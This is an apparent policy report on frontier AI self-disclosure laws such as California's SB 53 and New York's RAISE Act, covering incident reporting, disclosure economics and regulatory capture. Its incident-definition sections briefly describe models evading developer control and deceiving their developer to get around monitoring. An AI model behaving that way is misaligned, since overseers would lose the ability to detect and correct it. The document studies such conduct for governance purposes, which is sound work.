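# Do self-disclosure rules for frontier AI developers produce oversight or protect established companies?

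## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and what is the dispute about?

Self-disclosure rules for frontier AI require the developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their own conduct. A company must publish an account of how it handles dangerous capabilities, describe the tests it ran before releasing a model, and tell officials about serious incidents. California enacted the first American law of this kind, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union imposes its own duties on developers of the same class of models.

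Supporters say that governments cannot regulate a technology without information about it, and that the companies hold most of that information. Critics answer that the leading companies helped shape the rules, can comply with documents they were already publishing, and gain protection from newer competitors and tougher regulation. Much of the disagreement is about what the statutes count as an incident, who reads the report, and what that reader may do next.

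### The basic terms

A *self-disclosure regime* is a set of rules under which firms themselves produce the information that a regulator or the public receives about their conduct. For example, a taxpayer fills in a tax return, and the tax office may compare it with bank records. *Verification* means checking a report against evidence that the reporting party does not control, as the tax office does with bank records. A self-disclosure regime can include a lot of verification or none.

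*Oversight* here means a regulator's ability both to learn and judge what a firm does and to make the firm change it.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. *Information capture* occurs when a regulator depends on the firms it regulates for the facts and expertise it needs to judge them, and it can arise without lobbying. *Entrenchment* is a lasting advantage that a rule gives established firms over new or smaller rivals. It usually results from *compliance cost*, which is what a firm spends to meet a rule. Part of that cost is fixed, meaning it does not grow with the firm's size, so it burdens small firms more than big ones.

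Capture and entrenchment often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A well-meant rule can accidentally entrench the leading companies, and an industry can weaken a rule so much that it burdens no one, including newcomers.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes most of its duties only on *large frontier developers*. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

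Most of the duties refer to *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that reaches people one at a time, however common, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

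The central document is the *frontier AI framework*, a company's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must cover ten topics in it, including the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the risks of using a model inside the company, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The developer must review the framework every year. The law also requires more than disclosure, because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework is violating the law.

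Each company largely decides what goes into its framework. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company that promises little therefore has few commitments it could breach. It may also change its commitments, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone can read a framework, so researchers can compare companies and customers can switch to a competitor, but only the state Attorney General can sue over a breach.

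When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. A developer below the revenue line need only give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The "system cards" that companies already publish with new models can meet the requirement. The law allows developers to publish the report at release, so officials may first read it on the day customers get the model. The law has no approval stage at which officials could object.

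Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries may be the most valuable filings, because a company can use a model in-house before anyone outside has access to it, and outsiders have few ways of learning what the model does. Developers file them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests and requires the office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Another clause lets officials forward incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor or other agencies, but it does not mention these summaries. *Risk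 Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that developers keep significant discretion over what to include. An official may well receive a summary that describes a real danger, but the act prescribes no next step.

Every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, must also report any *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office must review each developer's report and may forward it. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office need not review them. From 1 January 2027,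 the office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report on the incidents, anonymized and aggregated.

Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident concerns harm that has already happened: stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a loss of control that causes death or injury. The theft of a company's best model would not count if nobody was hurt. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that such a clause determines whether an event that has not yet caused harm is reportable.

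That clause is narrow. Nearly every incident discussed in *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misbehaviour by AI systems, appears to fall outside the California definition, although the study leaves the status of any given case to legal analysis. If that reading is right, officials could infer very little about how models behave from a lack of reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the need for secrecy permits, and they must keep the full text for five years. The act gives officials no procedure for requesting that text, though the Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit.

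SB 53 also protects some employees who report risks without going through management. A developer may not silence or punish a *covered employee* for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. But covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

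The penalties are small. A large frontier developer that fails to publish or file, makes a materially false statement, or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the market leaders it is far less. The penalty clause does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents. The act also does not give the Office of Emergency Services any power to inspect a laboratory, demand test data or delay a release.

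### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 repeat California's thresholds and its definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for its duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice describes those duties in more detail.

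| Law | In force | Deadline for incident reports | Who receives them | Main differences from California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Registration and fees; the office can add reporting duties by rule |
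| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Registration and fees; yearly outside audit |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act since 1 August 2024, with duties phased in | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days by severity under the code | The European Commission's AI Office | Lower computing threshold |

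New York has gone further than California in setting up an office to read the filings. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's text on the New York State Senate site requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic in the framework, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. The state office may pass internal-use summaries to other agencies. But New York's act has no whistleblower section.

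A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. It must also pay a share of the costs of the office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). DIGIT's registration portal is open, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire only in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A new centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. That gives the office a source of expertise outside the companies, which could matter a good deal for information capture.

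Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to supply machine-readable risk summaries, which should make it easier to compare companies. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 for every day that a large developer operates without registering.

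According to Brookings, California requires frontier AI developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the EU has them make private submissions to regulators. Brookings also considers California's enforcement lighter.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as together forming a de facto national compliance standard, since developers deploy their models nationwide. The federal government could still displace them. A December 2025 executive order targeted state AI laws, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress. The state laws also let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated as at least equivalent.

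### The case that disclosure supplies missing evidence

Legislators who act early on AI may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, call this an evidence dilemma and present the law as a way to ease it. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and then checks what they say.

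The argument for mandatory disclosure is strongest on matters that outsiders can't observe. Without a law, California learns about the risks of an unreleased model only if the company chooses to disclose them. SB 53 requires large developers that assess those risks to file a summary. A company that files a false summary faces a penalty, and safety staff who know it is false can report it to the Attorney General. The law also covers companies that had disclosed less than their peers. The Legislature found in the bill that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

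Supporters can add that disclosure rules have so far been a starting point for stricter ones. New York and Illinois took California's text and shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul is considering a requirement for emergency shut-off mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). This is some evidence that a mild law does not block stricter ones. It is weaker evidence that disclosure informs later laws, because both states legislated before California's first annual report on incidents was due.

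Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Companies and regulators are hiring from the same small pool of experts, which makes this difficult even if everyone acts in good faith. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

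### The case that disclosure protects the leaders

Critics can argue from the same legislative finding that if the major developers already had frameworks, the law required little new of them. Brookings writes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, and reports that Anthropic endorsed the final bill and noted how closely it matched the company's own practice. For very little extra spending, a leading company can tell customers, courts and legislators that it complies with the state's frontier safety law. This would help leading companies most when a legislature is weighing something stricter, such as approval before release, because the companies can reply that the state already has a law on frontier safety.

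The barrier is fixed cost. A challenger that crosses the thresholds needs people to write the framework, run the assessments, handle incidents and deal with three state governments, and in New York and Illinois it must also help fund the regulator. The leaders spread the same costs over much larger revenues. Brookings reports that some observers fear a regulatory cliff, where companies hold their training runs just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Some venture capital investors worry that companies the law does not cover will also come under pressure to comply.

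The thresholds are also the best reply to this argument. A start-up with no frontier model has no reporting duties under SB 53, and a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has only the short release report, the incident duty and some obligations to employees. A company above that line can surely afford a compliance team. So if the laws hold back rivals, they must do so near the thresholds or through the expectations of investors and customers, and both effects are harder to detect than a licence fee. The rules may also burden some of the biggest companies more than others. One that had published little now has to catch up with competitors that had published a lot, which is what Brookings means by saying the law levels the playing field.

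### Four possible outcomes

A disclosure law could produce oversight, protect established companies, do both, or do neither. Oversight depends on whether officials can check what a company writes and act on it, while protection for established companies depends on how the law's costs fall across companies of different sizes. Each of the four outcomes would have different signs.

| | Established firms gain no lasting advantage | Established firms gain a lasting advantage |
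|---|---|---|
| Officials can learn, judge and correct | Oversight alone: officials act on a filing, the company changes its conduct, and new developers keep crossing the thresholds | Both: officials correct conduct, while the cost of compliance leads challengers to stay small, sell up or quit |
| Officials cannot | Neither: filings pile up without consequence, and no company's market position changes because of them | Entrenchment alone: filings change nothing inside the leading companies, while challengers bear costs that the leaders hardly notice |

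Evidence of oversight must show that an official learned something from a filing that was not already public, concluded that it was a problem, and got the company to do something it would not otherwise have done. The number of documents received doesn't show this. Zero incident reports could mean that no qualifying incidents occurred that year, or that companies missed or concealed them. A clear failure would be a qualifying incident that a journalist or outside researcher uncovered after the reporting deadline had passed.

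Only a handful of companies built frontier models before any of these laws existed, and the price of computing power is enough to explain why. The small number today is therefore weak evidence that the laws entrench established companies. Better evidence would be a developer that capped a training run to stay under a law's threshold, an investor who backed out because of compliance costs, or figures comparing those costs across companies of different sizes. A large company might support a disclosure law to burden its rivals, to avoid something worse, or because it thinks the law is right, so its support doesn't settle the question.

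Some design choices affect both oversight and competition. The outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should give officials more reliable evidence than a company's own statements, but their cost will burden a company just over the revenue threshold far more than OpenAI or Google.

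## Why would a company report its own problems truthfully?

Bad news about a product lowers demand for it, so the maker has a reason to hide what it knows. But economists have found conditions under which a firm reveals everything, even when no law requires it to. Laws like SB 53 let companies decide much of what goes in their filings, so it matters how closely frontier AI meets those conditions.

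### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A closed box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyer knows that the seller knows. The seller may not lie, but he may be vague or say nothing. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller expects the buyer to reason this way, so he states the true number.

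Economists call this process *unravelling*. Suppose buyers at first paid for 50 apples, the average, when a box had no label. Every seller with more than 50 would then add a label. The average unlabelled box would now hold about 25, so sellers with more than 25 would add labels too, and so on until only empty boxes had no label. Grossman showed that the result holds even for a monopolist.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, such as a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. The regulator's best strategy is extreme scepticism, assuming that the firm withholds a fact only if it is very unfavourable. If a developer published its test results on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons, a sceptical official would assume that the biological weapons tests went badly.

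The argument holds only if someone can check the company's statements. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which any buyer can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its safeguards are "robust" is closer to the doctor's. Disclosure must also be free, and readers must know that the company has the information and draw the right conclusion if it stays silent.

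The firm must also have something to lose by staying silent. In Grossman's model, buyers pay less for an unlabelled box, but a California official who suspects the worst about an AI model cannot delay its release. Silence therefore hurts the firm only if customers, investors or courts act on the suspicion.

AI companies have voluntarily disclosed far less than the theory of unravelling predicts. Just before SB 53 took effect, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Companies disclosed more about what their models could do. According to the index, capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could increase liability and invite lawsuits.

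### How bad news stays hidden

Those lawsuits are one cost of disclosure. The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, firms disclose only news above a threshold, and that a higher cost raises the threshold (summarized in Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

In a simplified example, suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each point is worth $1 million to a company once the public believes it, and publishing costs $10 million. A company that scores 20 nets $10 million by publishing. If every company below 20 stays silent, their average score is 10, so staying silent is also worth $10 million, and 20 is the threshold above which companies publish. If publishing costs $30 million, the threshold rises to 60, and at $50 million nobody publishes. Richarson adds Verrecchia's later result that more precise information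 lowers the threshold because withholding it hurts the firm more. Better safety tests could therefore make silence more damaging to a company.

Bad news can stay hidden even when publishing is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts whose release would not harm the business. His explanation was that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has anything to disclose, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. With the same scores as before and free publication, companies scoring below about 24 do best by staying quiet if one company in ten has no test results and cannot prove it. If half have no results, the threshold rises to about 41.

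Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory how readers interpret silence. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. A fully sceptical receiver would guess 1 whenever the sender stayed silent. If receivers guess 2 instead, a sender who holds a 1 gains by hiding it.

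In the experiment, senders disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. Officials who read AI filings for a living may well be more suspicious than experimental subjects, but they will get little feedback, because they may never learn what a company left out.

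In one version of Milgrom's model, the reader can take in only some of the facts, so the firm reports the most favourable ones. The reader can infer that the rest are less favourable but doesn't learn what they are. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, which gives them a similar choice about which facts to include.

### When reporting costs less than silence

If companies obey a legal duty to report, officials no longer have to draw inferences from their silence. Arun Malik added self-reporting to the economic theory of law enforcement in a 1993 paper on pollution, as did Kaplow and Shavell in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Kaplow and Shavell found two advantages. The state saves the cost of detecting people who report themselves, and those people bear less risk because they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain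 one.

A company that has found a problem can compare two costs. Let *K* be the total cost of reporting, including staff time, any sanction for the conduct it reveals, and lost business. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities discover an unreported problem, and *F* the penalty for hiding it. Silence then has an expected cost of *p* × *F*, and a company that cares only about average cost reports if

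*K* ≤ *p* × *F*.

If a company that hides a problem has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined SB 53's maximum of $1 million, hiding it costs $100,000 on average. When reporting the problem would cost more than that, the company saves money by staying silent.

Discovery would also bring commercial losses (*L*), such as those from cancelled contracts and lawsuits, so the condition becomes *K* ≤ *p* × (*F* + *L*). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses nearly the same formula for compliance with data-protection law. The table shows the most a report can cost before silence becomes cheaper, using invented figures for commercial losses.

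| Chance of discovery | $1 million penalty only | Penalty plus $10 million loss | Penalty plus $100 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $110,000 | $1.01 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $5.5 million | $50.5 million |
| 90% | $900,000 | $9.9 million | $90.9 million |

Suppose reporting a problem would cost a company $10 million in business. A $1 million penalty for hiding it would not by itself make reporting worthwhile, even if discovery were certain. If discovery would also bring the same $10 million loss, the company is better off reporting only when the chance of discovery is at least 91 percent. New York's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation would lower that threshold to 77 percent. But if exposure of a cover-up would cost $100 million, a 10 percent chance of discovery is enough. For a large developer, then, fear of scandal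 is probably a much stronger reason to report than the statutory penalty.

This is also why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* emphasizes detection more than fines. With a $100 million loss, a $1 million fine, and a 10 percent chance of discovery, doubling the fine raises the expected cost of silence from $10.1 million to $10.2 million, while doubling the chance of discovery raises it to $20.2 million.

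Confidentiality lowers the cost of reporting. California's annual report on incidents will be anonymized, so a company may expect to spend little on an incident report beyond the time of its staff and lawyers. If that comes to $50,000, a 5 percent chance of discovery is enough to make reporting worthwhile, even if discovery would cause no commercial loss. But anonymity also means that customers and researchers learn less, and they are the people whose suspicion would punish a silent company.

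A report can also expose the company that files it to a penalty. Suppose it reveals that the company broke its own safety framework. That violation carries a maximum penalty of $1 million, the same as failing to report. If the state sought the maximum for each violation, a company that reported would pay $1 million, while one that stayed silent would pay $2 million if caught. Staying silent would therefore cost less on average whenever the chance of being caught was below 50 percent.

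Kaplow and Shavell's approach suggests a lower penalty for companies that report their own violations. If a company that stays silent has a 10 percent chance of being caught and therefore expects to pay $200,000 on average, a penalty of just under $200,000 for reporting would make reporting the better choice and leave the deterrent almost unchanged. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) proposed a similar measure, a safe harbour that would protect developers from some liability for what they disclose. A safe harbour from all liability would encourage reports but remove the penalty for the conduct itself.

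The theory so far depends on the chance that a lie is discovered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 32 percent in one audit and about 69 percent over three. California's act provides for no inspections, so discovery there depends on employees, journalists, outside researchers and lawsuits. No finite penalty can deter a profitable lie that nobody can detect. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about operators who tell an insurer they are running one AI model and then run another.

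The inequality treats a company as a single decision-maker, but people within it may have different incentives. A safety researcher who wants to report an incident may bear little of the commercial loss, while an executive who wants to conceal it may have a bonus at stake. Whistleblower protection makes discovery more likely and gives the researcher more leverage to argue for disclosure.

### The incentive not to look

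So far we have assumed that the company already knows about the problem. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that choose whether to find out. If what firms know is held fixed, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers can use the information. But firms learn more about their products when disclosure is voluntary, since they can keep quiet if the results are bad. This can make the voluntary rule better for society.

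Suppose a test costs $1 million. It has an 80 percent chance of a good result, which would bring in $5 million of extra business, and a 20 percent chance of a bad one, which would cost the company $30 million if it became public. Customers cannot tell a company that hides a result from one that never tested. A company free to hide a bad result expects to gain $3 million from the test and runs it, but one that must publish whatever it finds expects to lose $3 million and doesn't. When disclosure is voluntary, someone at the company at least learns of the danger and has the chance to fix it.

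Liability law changes the incentive only in some cases. Polinsky and Shavell get the same result under negligence, where a firm pays for harm only if it was careless. Under strict liability, where it pays regardless of care, mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent because information about risk no longer matters to consumers. This result is less reassuring for catastrophic risk, where the damage could exceed what any company can pay.

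Lawyers already publish guidance on drafting corporate documents to minimize litigation risk, and companies have lost cases because staff had discussed dangers in writing, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The paper concludes that unless documentation is required and scrutinized, developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, firms bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and it expects the same in AI.

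*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from case studies of nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that transparency reduces legal exposure for responsible developers. That may well be true, since a company with good safety practices gains by disclosing them. But the argument gives much less reassurance to a company that suspects its own practices are poor.

A duty to test is the more direct answer. If the law requires a test, a company that stays ignorant by not testing breaks the law, and an official can check whether a test took place more easily than what the company privately suspected. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, lists model evaluation standards alongside incident reporting among the requirements of the California and EU rules. In California, though, a company chooses the tests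 in its own framework and can choose ones that its model is likely to pass, so a duty to test has to specify how hard the tester must try.

Testing before release also doesn't cover what happens afterwards. The deadline for reporting an incident starts only once the developer knows of it or has grounds to believe it occurred, so it may never start for a company that barely monitors its models.

A broader duty to report could lead companies to reveal less. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that overly broad reporting triggers could discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early warnings, and it prefers voluntary channels for near misses. Its members have an interest in narrow triggers, but Polinsky and Shavell's model partly supports this concern, because a company that had to report every anomaly would have a reason to log fewer of them. Requiring companies to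 monitor and keep logs would address that problem better than defining incidents narrowly.

### What recent models of AI regulation assume

Formal work on AI regulation from 2025 and 2026 mostly studies problems related to self-reporting rather than self-reporting itself. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety for the maker of a general-purpose model, the firm that adapts it, or both, and strictly penalises non-compliance. A weak minimum imposed only on the adapting firm can make the final product less safe. But the paper treats safety as a level the regulator can enforce, and omits officials' dependence on the company to tell them what that level is. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) examines how a laboratory should release a model with dangerous uses, and does not address self-reporting.

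*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats regulation as a mechanism design problem in which model providers know things the regulator does not. The regulator looks for rules under which each provider's best strategy leads to the outcome the regulator wants. This assumes that the regulator can choose the rules and attach consequences to them, whereas an office that receives filings under SB 53 has to work with the existing statute.

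*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) studies buyers in experimental markets where the quality of AI systems is hidden. It compares partial disclosure, in which labels carry only some of the information, with full disclosure as an upper bound. Partial disclosure is closer to a developer publishing only favourable benchmarks, but these buyers can buy elsewhere, and the people at risk from a catastrophic failure may not be customers.

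The closest match to incident reporting comes from banking. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models financial institutions that report suspicions of money laundering and earn rewards for accuracy. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium if the reward exceeds the costs of compliance and of leaked information. The proof assumes that what an institution reports does not affect the chance of the truth eventually coming out. That is plausible for a bank transfer, which leaves records at other banks. But when an AI model deceives its developer during internal use, the only evidence may be in the developer's own logs, so the truth may never come out unless the company reports it.

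## How can a rule burden the leading companies and still benefit them?

A company that must report on itself can lobby over how the law defines that duty. It may want a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more or prevents something worse for the company. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have described several ways this can happen. They often call all of them capture, but each leads to different predictions about a disclosure law, and some don't require anyone to act in bad faith.

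### What an industry wants from the state

The economist George Stigler set off the modern debate in 1971, when he argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry can use the state's power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Established firms often prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners wanted import quotas, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that readers now identify the article with "regulatory capture", although it never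 uses the phrase.

On Stigler's view, leading AI developers with enough political power would seek disclosure duties that slow newcomers down. His theory can also explain exemptions for small companies, which might seem to contradict it. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulation tends to treat them better than a cartel would. Under the 1959 oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Because the theory can explain both barriers and exemptions, it is hard to test against SB 53, whose heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue.

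Sam Peltzman generalized the theory in 1976. In his model, a politician wants support from consumers as well as from the industry, so neither side gets everything it wants. He later softened Stigler's conclusion. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he argues that rules which on balance improve health or safety can still favour large firms, because these firms cope far better with high administrative costs. A disclosure law could therefore make AI safer and also entrench the leading companies, even if no one designed it to entrench them.

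### When a firm gains from a cost it also pays

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a firm profits from a cost increase that it also bears. In the paper's model, a dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals follow it. If the rivals' costs go up, they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

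Their condition depends on how far the price rises when the dominant firm keeps its output constant:

Δ*p* = Δ*MC* × (1 − *s*)*e* / [(1 − *s*)*e* + *d*]

Here Δ*MC* is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer), and *s* is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, rivals expand their output by *e* percent and customers cut their purchases by *d* percent.

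Suppose the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, *e* is 2 and *d* is 1. If a rule adds $1 to the rivals' cost of serving each customer, the price rises by about 44 cents. If the dominant firm's own average cost rises by 10 cents, it earns 34 cents more per customer. It doesn't have to sell at a loss or drive anyone out of business, which is why Salop and Scheffman considered the strategy more credible than predatory pricing. They noted that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

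The model fits a disclosure law less well than it first seems to. A safety framework costs about the same to write whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion, so requiring one hardly changes rivals' marginal cost. If Δ*MC* is zero, the price effect disappears. A fixed cost helps the leader only if it makes a rival leave the market, sell its business or stay out. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs.

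### A fixed cost, with and without an exemption

As an invented example, suppose the full set of disclosure duties costs any company $5 million a year and a lighter set costs $200,000. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue, first if every company has the full duties, and then if only companies with revenue above $500 million have them and the rest have the lighter set.

| Annual revenue | No exemption | Threshold at $500 million |
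|---|---|---|
| $20 million (small) | 25% | 1% |
| $400 million (middling) | 1.25% | 0.05% |
| $499 million (just under the line) | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| $501 million (just over the line) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $40 billion (giant) | 0.0125% | 0.0125% |

Without an exemption, the rule costs the small company 2,000 times as large a share of its revenue as it costs the giant. The threshold removes 96 percent of the cost for the small and medium-sized companies and leaves the giant's cost unchanged.

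Costs also jump at the revenue threshold. A company that goes from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes on another $4.8 million in costs. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs about $24 million in new revenue to cover them. A company growing at 5 percent a year would need about a year to do that. One that doubles its revenue every year would hardly notice the added costs, because its revenue would go from $499 million to almost $1 billion.

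The added burden at the rule's threshold matters most to a company that is growing slowly or whose owners are thinking of selling. A large company that already has a compliance department can buy one near the threshold at little extra cost, which gives the smaller company's owners another reason to sell.

Comparing a rule's cost with revenue can also exaggerate the burden, because a frontier AI company may spend heavily on training before it sells much. A challenger with $20 million in sales may have raised $2 billion from investors, and a $5 million cost is only 0.25 percent of that.

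### Why leaders may prefer a mild rule

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle went to work for a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to find companies fighting costly rules, but some feared that he and his colleagues would get rid of the rules. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal liquor while the bars are shut. The Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists* gives his broader thesis that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it.

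In Yandle's account, the Baptists get the bar closures they asked for. Likewise, if safety advocates and a leading AI developer support the same disclosure law, the developer's profit doesn't make the advocates wrong. But the account suggests that the developer will back the advocates on measures that burden it little and not on those that burden it heavily.

A leading company can gain from a disclosure law even if the law keeps no competitors out. Suppose disclosure costs a developer $5 million a year, while a requirement for approval before release would cost it $500 million a year in delays. The developer breaks even if the disclosure law lowers the chance of the approval requirement by 1 percentage point. If the law lowers that chance from 30 to 20 percent, the developer avoids an average of $50 million a year in delay costs. Smaller rivals that would also have needed approval share the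 benefit, so this protects the industry from oversight more than it protects one company from another.

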